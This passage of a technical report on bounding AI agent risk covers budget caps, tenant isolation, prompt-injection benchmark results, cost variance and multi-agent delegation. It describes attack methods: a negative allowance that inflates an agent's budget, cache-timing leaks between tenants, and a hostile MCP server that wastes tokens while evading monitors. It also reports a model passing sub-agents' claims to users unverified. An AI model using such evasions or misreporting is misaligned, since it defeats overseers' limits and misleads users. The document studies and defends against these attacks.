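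Zhu and Wang propose keeping the money reserved until reliable evidence shows what happened, however long that takes. If no evidence ever arrives, the software writes the amount off as spent. This can lock up money that nobody spent, but the total stays within the budget.

The software that enforces a budget also needs testing. *Concordat* (2026), a system for structuring agents' sessions, gives each sub-agent an allowance and subtracts it from the delegating agent's budget. An early version accepted negative allowances, so an agent could have increased its own budget by giving a sub-agent an allowance of -$10. The developers have since fixed this.

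### Purchases and payment limits

Mastercard, Visa and Google have enabled agents to buy things for users, according to IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card*. Jordan Mauriello, technology chief at the IT company SHI, told IT Brew that people widen an agent's permissions to solve one problem and then forget to narrow them. Mauriello wants banks to build in permissions that expire automatically, so that safety doesn't depend on users remembering to narrow them.

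A payment limit should also keep a running total. Zhu and Wang point out that AIP, a protocol for agents' identities and permissions, can put a dollar ceiling in a credential but doesn't track what the agent has already spent. If the ceiling is $500 and no other software adds up the payments, the agent could make ten payments of $500, each within the limit. A map that recorded the exposure as $500 would then understate it by a factor of ten.

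A prepaid wallet is simpler. Khan mentions ATXP, a payment provider that rejects an agent's requests once its wallet is empty. The greatest possible loss is then the wallet's balance, unless automatic top-ups are on. Refunds usually come out of the company's main account, so they need a limit on each refund and on the daily total.

### The loss before anyone notices

Without a hard stop, the loss depends on how quickly someone reacts:

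loss before detection = spending rate × time to notice and stop it

PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer whose charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes, or $10 a minute. At that rate:

| Time to stop the spending | Loss |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $100 |
| 8 hours, overnight | $4,800 |
| 24 hours | $14,400 |

The Gemini spending caps that Google announced in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* have a delay of roughly ten minutes, and customers pay for any excess during that time. Actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear in Google Cloud's billing reports, so someone who relies on those reports could easily miss overspending for a full day. An alert helps stop overspending sooner only if someone reads it and has the authority to stop the agent.

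The formula is most useful for stolen credentials, because the thief chooses how fast to spend, up to the account's rate limit. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn about keys that several agents share. Giving each agent its own key, in a project with its own hard limit, restricts what a thief can spend and lets an operator cancel one key without stopping every agent.

### When a hard stop does harm

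Suppose an agent is moving 300 deliveries to a new courier. If it cancels all the old bookings and then reaches its spending cap before making any new ones, the cap saves a few dollars but leaves 300 customers without a delivery.

Avilla shows that a session stopped by Anthropic's cap keeps its files and conversation, and continues if someone raises the cap. The cancelled bookings, however, stay cancelled in the meantime. A run that reaches Docker's cap ends without an offer to continue.

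A cap on a whole organisation can do wider damage because it applies to every project. OpenAI warns that hard limits can interrupt live services. An attacker could use up the month's budget in a denial-of-wallet attack and shut down a company's support agent. Separate project limits would confine the shutdown to one agent.

Warning the model that its budget is running out can help it finish its work tidily. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token countdown that does this, but the budget is advisory, so the organisation still needs a hard cap. It can also set a lower limit for new tasks. With a $400 daily cap, for example, the software could refuse new tasks at $350 and keep the last $50 for tasks already under way. For the deliveries, the safest fix is to make each new booking before cancelling the old one, so that every customer has at least one booking whenever the agent stops.

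### Falling prices and fixed caps

A dollar cap also limits how much an agent can do, but less so as models get cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (summarised in Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

If an agent costs $2 per run, a cap of $400 a day allows 200 runs. If the cost per run falls 13-fold, the same cap allows 2,600. The agent can then send 13 times as many emails and change 13 times as many records without exceeding its budget. Refund amounts don't fall with the price of tokens, so at one $50 refund per run, the most the agent could refund in a day would rise from $10,000 to $130,000.

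Few organisations will see exactly this change. The estimate ranges from 7-fold to 19-fold a year depending on the type of task, and Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. The estimate also assumes that customers always switch to the cheapest model that is good enough, as Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains. A customer who moved from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 got a better model, but the price per token fell by only 20%.

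The map should therefore limit the number of runs, messages and refunds directly, as well as token spending. Whoever maintains it should recalculate how much activity the dollar cap allows whenever the agent switches to a cheaper model.

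## Calculating how many customers one failure can reach

A spending cap limits what an agent can cost its owner, but one error by a shared agent can still harm many of the owner's customers at once. If a helpdesk company runs a support agent for 400 shops (its tenants), the risk map should record how many of them a failure could reach. It may need several numbers, because a fault that delays 50 shops might expose the data of only one.

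*Building multi-tenant architectures for agentic AI on AWS* (AWS, 2025) describes three ways to serve many tenants. In a siloed deployment, each tenant has its own copy of the agent and its own computing resources. In a pooled deployment, all tenants share them. A hybrid deployment might give each shop its own billing agent but use one search agent for everyone, so a fault in the search agent can still reach all 400 shops.

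In a pooled deployment, an identifier on each request keeps the tenants separate. When a shop's employee logs in, the software looks up the shop and attaches its identifier to the request. Every later component should use that identifier to decide which records and credentials to use. The identifier must come from the login, not from the model's output, because the model could output the wrong one. For tools that use MCP, AWS suggests that the MCP server use the identifier to obtain a credential that gives access only to that tenant's resources.

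### Telling the agent versus restricting the database

Suppose one database table holds the orders of all 400 shops. The company could tell the agent in its prompt to show only the current shop's orders, or it could make the database return only those orders.

| | Instruction in the prompt | Rule in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the agent can retrieve | All 400 shops' | The current shop's |
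| The model looks up the wrong shop | Another shop's orders appear | The search finds nothing |
| A prompt injection asks for every order | Up to 400 shops exposed | 1 shop exposed |

*Row Security Policies*, part of the manual for the widely used database PostgreSQL, describes rules that limit which rows each database user can read, add, change or delete. But PostgreSQL never applies these rules to its most powerful accounts, and normally doesn't apply them to the account that owns the table. If a developer connects the agent through the owner's account, the agent can read all 400 shops' orders even if the rules are written correctly.

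Many applications also share one database login across all tenants and store the current tenant's identifier in a setting that the rule checks. An agent that writes its own database commands could change that setting. The agent should either use a separate login for each tenant or be limited to fixed queries.

### Six routes between tenants

| Route | What spreads | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| One credential valid for all tenants | Data, damage | A credential for one tenant, issued for each request |
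| Shared memory, search index or cache | Data, and damage from planted instructions | A separate store or cache key for each tenant |
| Shared machines | Delay, and data left behind in files | Separate workers; a fresh sandbox for each run |
| A shared usage quota | Delay | A limit for each tenant |
| A supplier holding many customers' credentials | Data, damage | Narrow, short-lived credentials in separate stores |
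| A shared model, prompt or configuration | Damage, delay, cost | Gradual updates; a fixed model version |

A credential that works for every tenant is usually the most serious of these, because any other mistake could then affect up to 400 customers. Data can leak between customers even without an attacker. In 2025, a bug in Asana's MCP server may have exposed some organisations' data to others.

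Shared memory can spread confidential data and malicious instructions between customers. AWS notes that a pooled agent can learn from the collective experience of all its customers. But the agent might also save a note about one shop's planned discount and retrieve it while helping a competitor. If someone hides a prompt injection in a complaint to one shop and the agent saves it, the same instruction could later influence its work for the other 399. Giving each shop its own memory and search index prevents this, but also stops the agent from using harmless lessons from one shop to help another.

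When customers share a quota, one customer's agent can delay service for all the others. Suppose the model provider accepts 8,000 requests a minute from the helpdesk company, an average of 20 per shop. If one shop's agent gets stuck in a loop and sends 7,600, the other 399 shops are left with about one request a minute each. A fixed allowance of 20 per shop would prevent this but waste most of the capacity when only 50 shops are busy. A cap of 400 per shop is a reasonable compromise, because a single runaway agent could then use only 5% of the quota.

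AWS recommends such limits where requests enter the system and where the agent calls the model or a shared tool. A monthly spending cap on the whole account needs to be divided among the shops in the same way.

The helpdesk company may also hold credentials for the shops' systems, such as their mailboxes and customer databases. Anyone who steals these can get into those systems without using the agent, as happened in the 2025 Salesloft Drift breach. The number of tenants then understates the harm. If each shop has records on 2,000 people, the stolen credentials expose 800,000 people.

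### Leakage through shared model caches

The caching that makes long runs cheaper can also leak information between tenants. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that the software normally looks up a stored copy by its text, regardless of who sent it, so one tenant's request can reuse another's copy if both begin with the same text. Cached text produces a faster answer, and some providers report how many tokens came from the cache. Either signal can reveal that another tenant recently sent the same text.

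This leaks much less than an open database would. A competitor who already had a copy of a shop's confidential instructions could learn that someone was still using them. Recovering unknown text is harder, though in *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) recovered a short planted text piece by piece through one commercial service.

Providers now largely keep their direct customers' prompt caches separate. In tests from autumn 2024, *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) detected caching at 8 of 17 providers, and 7 of those 8 shared a cache among all their users. At least five providers made changes after hearing the results. A year later, *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested three providers and found no sharing between accounts that used them directly.

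The sharing reappeared when customers went through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many providers under its own credentials. At one provider, Fahey found that every test request from a second customer hit the first customer's cached text, compared with only 4.8% at OpenAI. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider credentials. Sun and colleagues found the same weakness in all five open-source gateways they tested with a shared credential.

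Like the gateway, the helpdesk company appears to its provider as one customer, not 400 shops. Sun and colleagues report that Anthropic separates caches by workspace but allows an organisation only 100 workspaces, so 400 shops would have to share, with an average of four to a workspace. They propose a label that the software derives from each customer's login and that nobody else can forge. If the label comes after the public instructions, customers can still share the cached copy of those instructions while their private text stays separate. In the researchers' model, this raised costs by only 1.7–2.5%.

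How well the leak works on a busy server is less clear. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, scored how well response times distinguished cached from uncached text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score fell from 0.65 to 0.53 when other requests overlapped about 61% of the test, then recovered slightly under the heaviest load. But Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, used a signal that load affects less. On a test server at up to half its capacity, they could tell almost perfectly whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache. Neither result came from a commercial service, but a company shouldn't count on heavy traffic to hide its customers' text.

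Sun and Xiao also prove a general limit. If a tenant's request runs faster because of what another tenant sent, the extra speed reveals information about the other tenant. A provider can hide this information completely only by passing none of the saving on to tenants. Sun and Xiao therefore recommend a separate cache key for each group of users who don't trust one another.

Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid that choice with *CacheSolidarity*, which lets users share cached text until the pattern of reuse looks suspicious. They report up to 70% more reuse and 30% lower delay than with full separation. But when Sun and Xiao tested this defence, they could still detect the first reuse of another tenant's text in nearly every case. The 30% is much larger than the 1.7–2.5% partly because it measures time rather than money, and partly because the cheaper design still shares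 public instructions. For a support agent whose longest text is the same for every shop, the lower figure is probably the better guide.

### Cells and shuffle sharding for 400 tenants

AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023) describes cells as isolated copies of a service that should ideally share nothing with each other. A thin routing layer sends each customer's requests to the right cell. If 400 tenants are split evenly across eight cells, a failure in one cell reaches 400 / 8 = 50 tenants.

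Cells always reduce the worst case, but not necessarily the average. If each cell breaks down as often as the single large system did, eight cells have eight times as many breakdowns, each affecting an eighth as many customers. AWS argues that smaller systems break less often and are quicker to repair, which would lower the average too. The benefit is clearer when a customer's request triggers the failure, because splitting the system doesn't create more bad requests, and each one stops 50 shops instead of 400.

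AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* describes a way to get below 50. Amazon developed it for Route 53, its service for looking up internet addresses, because attackers often flood a single customer's address with traffic. Each customer gets a combination of workers (servers, for example), and the combinations overlap. With eight workers and two for each tenant, there are

8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possible pairs, and 400 / 28 ≈ 14 tenants on each pair.

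Suppose one shop sends requests that crash any worker handling them. It can crash only its own two:

| Workers in common with the faulty shop | Pairs | Tenants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | About 14, including the faulty shop | No service |
| One | 12 | About 171 | Service from the other worker |
| None | 15 | About 214 | Both workers still running |

If the company had instead divided the eight workers into four fixed pairs, 100 shops would have lost service.

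The six remaining workers now serve about 386 shops, or 64 each instead of the usual 50. Unless every worker has about 29% spare capacity, all of those shops could get slower service, even those that shared no worker with the faulty shop.

The method also requires software that retries a failed request on the tenant's other worker. Retrying an address lookup is harmless, but if an agent issued a refund just before its worker crashed, a retry could issue it again. Each refund therefore needs a reference number so the payment service can reject duplicates.

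The number of possible pairs grows quickly as workers are added. With 29 workers, there are 406 pairs, enough for each of the 400 shops to have its own. Route 53 assigns each customer's domain four of 2,048 virtual servers, which allows about 730 billion combinations.

Shuffle sharding is much less useful for protecting data than for limiting outages. Each of the eight workers serves seven of the 28 pairs, or 100 shops. An intruder who used one shop's agent to take over both of its workers could see requests from 13 pairs, about 186 shops, compared with 50 in a cell. An entry of "14 tenants" would be correct for an outage but far too low for a break-in. AWS suggests using shuffle sharding only within a cell, if at all, and notes that it is harder to use for components that store data.

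### Failures that reach every cell

AWS states plainly that cells were not intended to protect against single points of failure or the failure of something they all depend on. The router is one such point. For the helpdesk company, the credentials and the model matter more:

| Failure | Tenants within reach |
|---|---|
| A thief steals a credential for one shop | 1 |
| One cell stops working | 50 |
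| A thief steals a master credential | 400 |
| A faulty model update reaches all cells at once | 400 |
| The same update goes to one cell first, and someone notices in time | 50 |

A short calculation shows why a common cause matters so much. Let *p* be the probability that a given cell fails on a given day for reasons of its own, and *c* the probability that a shared cause stops all of them. For *n* cells,

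P(all cells fail) ≈ *c* + *p*ⁿ

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the probability that eight cells fail independently on the same day is 1 in 10²⁴, which is effectively zero. If *c* is 1 in 10,000, the total is also about 1 in 10,000, and adding more cells makes no difference. (Both probabilities are invented.)

One failure can also reach the customers of several companies. If 30 helpdesk companies build their agents on one model, a faulty update to that model can affect all their customers on the same morning, even if the companies share no database or credential. A prompt injection that works against one of the agents may also work against the others. The damage would still vary, because an agent that can only draft replies can do less harm than one that can issue refunds.

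A single faulty update to ordinary software has already disrupted many customers at once. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at organisations around the world. Model updates can also change behaviour for many users at once. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release because it made the model too flattering. Neither case involved agents at many companies taking the same harmful action, so they don't show how likely that is.

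A company can limit the reach of changes it controls, such as a new prompt, by updating one cell at a time. The first could be a test cell with no real customers. Gradual updates help only if people notice a fault before the next stage. At one cell a day, a fault not noticed until the fourth day has already reached 200 shops. A crashed agent is easy to spot, but one that starts rejecting valid refund claims might go unnoticed for weeks.

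The company has less control over the model itself. If the provider changes a model without changing its name, all eight cells get the new version at the same time. If the provider offers fixed versions, the company can choose one and move its cells to the next version in stages. Fixed versions don't help if the provider's whole service goes down, so the company would also need a second provider or staff who can take over.

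### How much isolation is worth paying for

Every extra copy of a system costs money even when it is idle, and someone has to update and monitor it. AWS lists higher infrastructure costs, greater complexity and the need for specialised tools among the drawbacks of cells. If each copy has a fixed cost of $100 a month (an invented figure), the choice looks like this:

| Copies | Tenants that one copy's failure can reach | Fixed cost per month | Per tenant |
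|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | $100 | $0.25 |
| 8 | 50 | $800 | $2 |
| 400 | 1 | $40,000 | $100 |

Going from one copy to eight costs $700 more a month and spares 350 shops when a copy fails. Going from eight to 400 costs another $39,200 a month and spares at most 49 more. Few shops would pay $100 a month for a separate copy, but a hospital might, and AWS reports that a surprising number of customers will pay for their own cell. The company could offer separate copies to those customers and keep the rest in eight cells.

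Database access rules and credentials that each open only one shop's records can reduce the reach of a data leak from 400 shops to 1 while the shops share the same machines, so protecting data doesn't require 400 copies. Most budgets should put these controls before cells, because eight cells that accept the same master credential cost eight times as much to run and still expose all 400 shops if someone steals that credential.

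## What controlled experiments show about tools, spending and delegation

Many figures in the calculations so far are invented, because permissions and price lists don't show how often an agent goes wrong or how much its runs vary. Experiments can replace some of these figures with measurements. Researchers change one feature of an agent or its setting, keep the rest the same, and compare the results. This can show whether the feature causes a failure and how large its effect is.

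An experiment can't show how often the failure will happen in a particular company, because the researchers decide how many attacks the agent faces. Suppose a prompt injection succeeds in 0.2% of attempts, and an agent reads 10,000 outside documents a day:

| Share of documents that are hostile | Attempts per day | Expected time between successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 50 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 14 years |
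| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 137 years |

The 0.2% comes from a test of a 2026 model, but the share of hostile documents is hypothetical, and it changes the answer by a factor of 1,000. No laboratory can measure that share for a particular company, and an attacker who targets the company can raise it overnight.

### Prompt injection tests since AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024), the benchmark that Muruaga later used, contains 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. In a typical case, a user asks the agent to summarise unread emails and forward the summary to a team lead, but one of the emails contains an instruction to send calendar entries to an outside server. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that software checks the simulated mailbox or bank account afterwards to see whether the email went out or the money moved, so the scoring doesn't depend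 on another model's judgement.

AgentDojo acknowledges that its attacks were relatively simple, and the models it tested are long out of date. A fixed set of attacks is also a poor substitute for testing against a person who notices what failed and tries something else.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered tool calling, coding and computer use. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, and every model failed at least once. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

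Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models. A helpdesk company that moved half the shops it serves to a second supplier's model would gain some protection against a faulty update, but it couldn't count on the second model to resist an attack that had worked on the first.

### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The better ones give a success rate for repeated attempts as well as for one. If attempts were independent, each with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

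1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The measured rates can be checked against this formula:

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8, a later Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, the same later benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

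The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the second from VentureBeat, and the last two from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The tests differ in difficulty, so only the last two rows can be compared with each other.

Repeated attempts raise the attacker's success rate in every row, but by less than the formula predicts. This is probably because scenarios differ, and a model may resist some of them however often the attacker tries but give way quickly in others. The single-attempt rate is the wrong figure for a risk map wherever an outsider can try again for free, for example by sending another email to a support address.

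The model still makes a large difference. On the later benchmark, Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, failed within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 20.0% of the time.

### The same model in a coding tool and a browser

The most relevant comparisons here come from system cards that test one model in several settings. VentureBeat reports that attackers never succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment, even with 200 attempts. The 78.6% in the table above is for the same model operating a graphical interface.

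Opus 4.8 shows a similar gap. According to VentureBeat, 7.03% of single attack attempts succeeded in a coding environment, and Anthropic's safeguards (extra checks around the model) cut this to 2.09%. In a browser, the success rate without safeguards was 31.5%. OpenAI's results show a similar pattern. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for attacks made directly in chat and higher rates for those that arrive through tools and outside content.

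These results show that, for prompt injection, the setting a model works in affects the likelihood as well as the impact. The first worked example of expected loss was therefore too simple in assuming that moving a model from read-only search to a production database changed only the impact of a mistake.

Comparing attack results for browser and coding agents doesn't show which feature of the setting is responsible for the difference. The agents have different tools, but they also read different material and faced different attackers. Anthropic used adaptive attack software for the coding test of Opus 4.8 and professional testers for the browser test. A cleaner experiment would keep the model, task and attack the same and add one tool at a time, or change one tool from read-only to read and write. Kim and colleagues argue in their survey that wider tool access gives attackers more targets,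 but they base this on analysis rather than measurement. Muruaga's gateway test does vary what the agent may do, but it starts with an agent that the attacker already controls, so it measures the impact of a successful attack rather than its likelihood.

Browser results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 gives these success rates without safeguards:

| Model | With extended thinking | Without |
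|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | Not stated |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 4.30% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 1.01% |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, with safeguards, Opus 5 had an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. This is a very good result, but even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, it is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

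Extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it acts, nearly doubled the rate for Opus 4.8 but slightly lowered it for Opus 5. An organisation that changes its model or this setting should therefore look up the result for the new combination.

### How much identical runs differ in cost

The formula for the cost of a long run depends on the number of steps, which varies from run to run. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the variation by running eight models four times each on every problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that show whether the agent fixed them. The most expensive run could use 30 times as many tokens as the cheapest on the same problem, but on average it cost only about twice as much.

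Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, studied fewer problems in more depth, with 2,700 runs of one model (Kimi K3) on five problems. The typical spread in cost between identical runs was a factor of 1.34. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of runs fall within that factor of the typical cost. At the highest thinking effort, where a run averaged $0.56, that range is $0.42 to $0.75.

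The two studies agree better than they seem to. With a spread of 1.34, the most expensive of four runs should cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, close to the average that Bai and colleagues found. But a thirtyfold difference would be practically impossible with that spread, so some combinations of model and problem must vary far more in cost than Smékal's did. A cap based on typical variation would cut those runs off.

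That may sacrifice little useful work. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each problem by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. Models also kept using tokens on problems they couldn't solve. Kimi-K2 used about two million more tokens on problems that no model solved than on those that every model solved, while the gap for GPT-5 was under half a million. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) describes agents that continued to polish a program after it had passed all its tests.

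### Input, output and the run-cost formula

Bai and colleagues' findings support the main idea behind the run-cost formula. Their agents sent the whole history back to the model at every step, and input tokens accounted for most of the cost even with caching. Under the formula, input grows with the square of the number of steps, which is slower than the exponential growth they describe.

In Smékal's study, by contrast, output made up only 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost, because the provider charged so little for the 96.3% of input that came from the cache. The split depends on prices, caching and how much the model reasons, so neither study's percentages apply to other deployments. An organisation that wants to cut costs should check its own bill before deciding whether to trim the context or reduce the number of steps.

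The wording of the task also affects spending. When Smékal cut a full specification down to a short user story, spending rose by 29.7% on average and by 115% on one problem. The agent solved the problems about as often but took more steps. Concrete examples of what the program should do were the most useful part of the specification. Better instructions made runs cheaper but no more consistent, so a spending cap is still needed.

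### Predicting the cost of a task

Agents are poor at predicting how many tokens they will use. Bai and colleagues asked each model to estimate its token use before it began. The correlation with actual use was at most 0.39, and every model guessed too low. Human experts' time ratings weren't a much better guide. Of the problems they rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

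A trial run makes cost forecasts more accurate. Smékal used data from four problems to predict the cost of a fifth under 32 combinations of instructions and thinking effort. One trial run, which cost 11 cents, reduced the typical error from 161% to 36%. Covering the actual cost in 90% of combinations required a budget of 1.9 times the prediction, or $0.95 for a forecast of $0.50. The exact multiplier is uncertain because the experiment covered only five problems and one model, but the procedure is cheap enough for any organisation to repeat on its own tasks.

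All these measurements come from coding tasks. A customer support agent's costs may vary less because its tasks are shorter, or they may vary more because customers are less predictable than test suites.

### A hostile tool that runs up the bill

Ordinary variation is small compared with what an attacker can cause. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hostile MCP server could make an agent waste tokens while still completing the user's task. They ran six models on 464 requests from the ToolBench and BFCL collections and compared each hostile server with its benign original.

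Output tokens rose by a factor of between 65 and 658. The largest factor was for Mistral Large, which went from 87 tokens per request to 57,255, and it is partly a result of the low starting point. Zhou and colleagues did not test Fable 5.2, but at its output price of $40 per million tokens, the same increase would raise the output cost of a request from about a third of a cent to $2.29. An agent with a $400 daily cap would reach it after about 175 such requests, and its remaining customers would get no service that day.

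The agents completed the task in 76–96% of the attacked runs, so a user who checked only the answer would usually notice nothing. The ordinary safeguards performed as follows:

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Cap of 16,384 tokens on each reply | Never exceeded, because the agent spread the waste over several replies |
| Filter for statistically unusual text | Could not tell the attack from ordinary tool text |
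| Models that monitor the run for suspicious behaviour | Flagged under 3% of attacks |
| Cap on tokens or tool calls per session | Limited the cost, but the attack used up most of what the cap allowed |

This supports the earlier point that a per-call limit does not limit the number of calls. Only the session caps contained the loss. They did not detect anything, so the organisation would also need to notice that an unusual number of runs were ending near the cap.

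The attack also roughly halved the speed of an unrelated, legitimate task on a shared server. For a company that runs its own models, one tenant's malicious tool could therefore slow down work for every other tenant on the same machines.

Zhou and colleagues ran the experiment in a simulator with prepared tool results and one tool per task. Newer models may abandon a pointless series of calls sooner. The attacker also has to control a server that the agent already uses. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a list of approved servers and versions, which would make that harder.

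### One agent or several

Sub-agents raise costs even when no one is attacking the system. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic's 2025 report that its multi-agent research system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. That figure doesn't show how much sub-agents add to the cost of a single agent, because the comparison is with a chat.

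Kim, Gu and colleagues made that comparison directly. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web research, office work and software engineering, for a total of 260 combinations. The tools, instructions and reasoning budget stayed the same, and only the arrangement of agents changed:

- **Single:** one agent does everything.
- **Independent:** several agents work alone, and the software joins their answers without comparing them.
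- **Central:** a first agent divides the work among sub-agents and checks what they return.
- **Debate:** the agents discuss the task with one another as equals.
- **Hybrid:** a first agent coordinates, and the sub-agents also talk to one another.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Steps per task | Failure rate relative to a single agent | "Trace-level" error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
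| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Central | 46.3% | 27.7 | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Debate | 47.7% | 26.1 | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 1.03 | 5.1 |

(The relative failure rates are calculated from the share of tasks solved.)

The averages combine tasks with very different results. In financial analysis, central coordination raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because separate agents could study a company's filings, news and operations at the same time. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, it lowered the rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. Each step in that task depends on the one before, so the extra agents mostly looked up things that a single agent could already see.

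### What the factor of 17.2 measures

The study's best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated agents 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent, because a single agent already failed 53.4% of the tasks. Even a system that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often.

A more general limit appears in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026). Suppose *n* agents each make an error with probability *p*, independently, and one error is enough to spoil the result. Then

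P(failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ *np*

so *n* agents can fail at most *n* times as often as one. A team of four could not reach 17.2 by this route.

The 17.2 is a different quantity, which Kim, Gu and colleagues estimated from the tokens in each run's records to measure the extra work that coordination failures cause. They put the ratio of failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3. In a risk map, the larger figures are therefore more relevant to cost exposure than to the chance of a wrong result. They need careful interpretation even for cost, because the amplification factor did not significantly predict success once the statistical model included the other features of each arrangement.

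Both measures favour checking. Groups of agents that checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while groups of independent agents made 4.6% more.

The study also complicates the earlier calculation in which each hand-off loses 5% of the user's constraints. Single agents, which make no hand-offs, failed to use information they already had in 15.8–25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% under central coordination. A hand-off can lose information, but the first agent can also recover some by comparing the results with the original request.

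That depends on the first agent doing the comparison. When Anthropic had another of its models review a draft of the Opus 5 system card, the reviewing model cited internal reports that Opus 5 can pass on sub-agents' claims to users without verifying them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and said it planned to test multi-agent settings. If a risk map counts the first agent as a check, it should name the test that showed the check works.

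### Stronger models and larger teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This is their most robust result. They first found it on four benchmarks, and when they added two more, it held for 15 of the 16 new combinations of model and benchmark. The replication is useful, although the same team ran it. By contrast, coordination overhead clearly rose with the number of tools on the first four benchmarks, but the effect was no longer statistically significant with all six.

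The models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old. Current models solve far more tasks alone, so if the 45% rule still holds, fewer tasks now benefit from splitting. But the experiment kept the reasoning budget fixed, whereas companies often add sub-agents to use a larger budget on a hard task. The largest teams had nine agents, so the results are weak evidence about a model that can coordinate a thousand.

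The earlier table assumed a fixed cost per agent. In the experiment, however, the number of steps grew faster than the number of agents (*n*), roughly in proportion to (*n* + 0.5)^1.72. By that formula, going from three agents to six nearly triples the steps. The table's estimates are therefore reasonable for sub-agents that work separately and report once, but too low for agents that keep consulting one another.

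### Depth and the number of agents

None of these results isolates the effect of delegation depth. In the centrally coordinated arrangement, every sub-agent reports to the first agent, so the depth is 1 whether the team has three agents or nine. The paper lists a "sequential depth" for each arrangement, but this counts rounds of messages, not successive hand-offs.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the first agent's instructions and recorded what share of the other agents adopted it. When agents worked in a chain, the error advanced one agent at a time. This shows how a mistake can travel the length of a chain, but not whether a long chain is worse than a wide team with the same number of agents.

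A direct test could use six agents, with the same model, task and total budget, in two arrangements:

| Arrangement | Depth | Fan-out | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| One first agent with five sub-agents | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Researchers could plant the same error in both, give both the same constraint (such as not contacting a supplier before Friday), and count how often the error and the constraint each survive. The results would replace the 95% in the earlier calculation with a measured value. They would also show whether limiting depth reduces mistakes or mainly helps people follow who asked whom to do what.

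## What tool registries and surveys show about deployed agents

Experiments show what happens in settings that researchers choose. Researchers find out which tools, permissions and controls organisations actually use by counting published tools, studying AI companies' logs, scanning the internet for open servers, and surveying managers. Each method covers only some of the four surfaces.

### How Stein counted 177,436 tools

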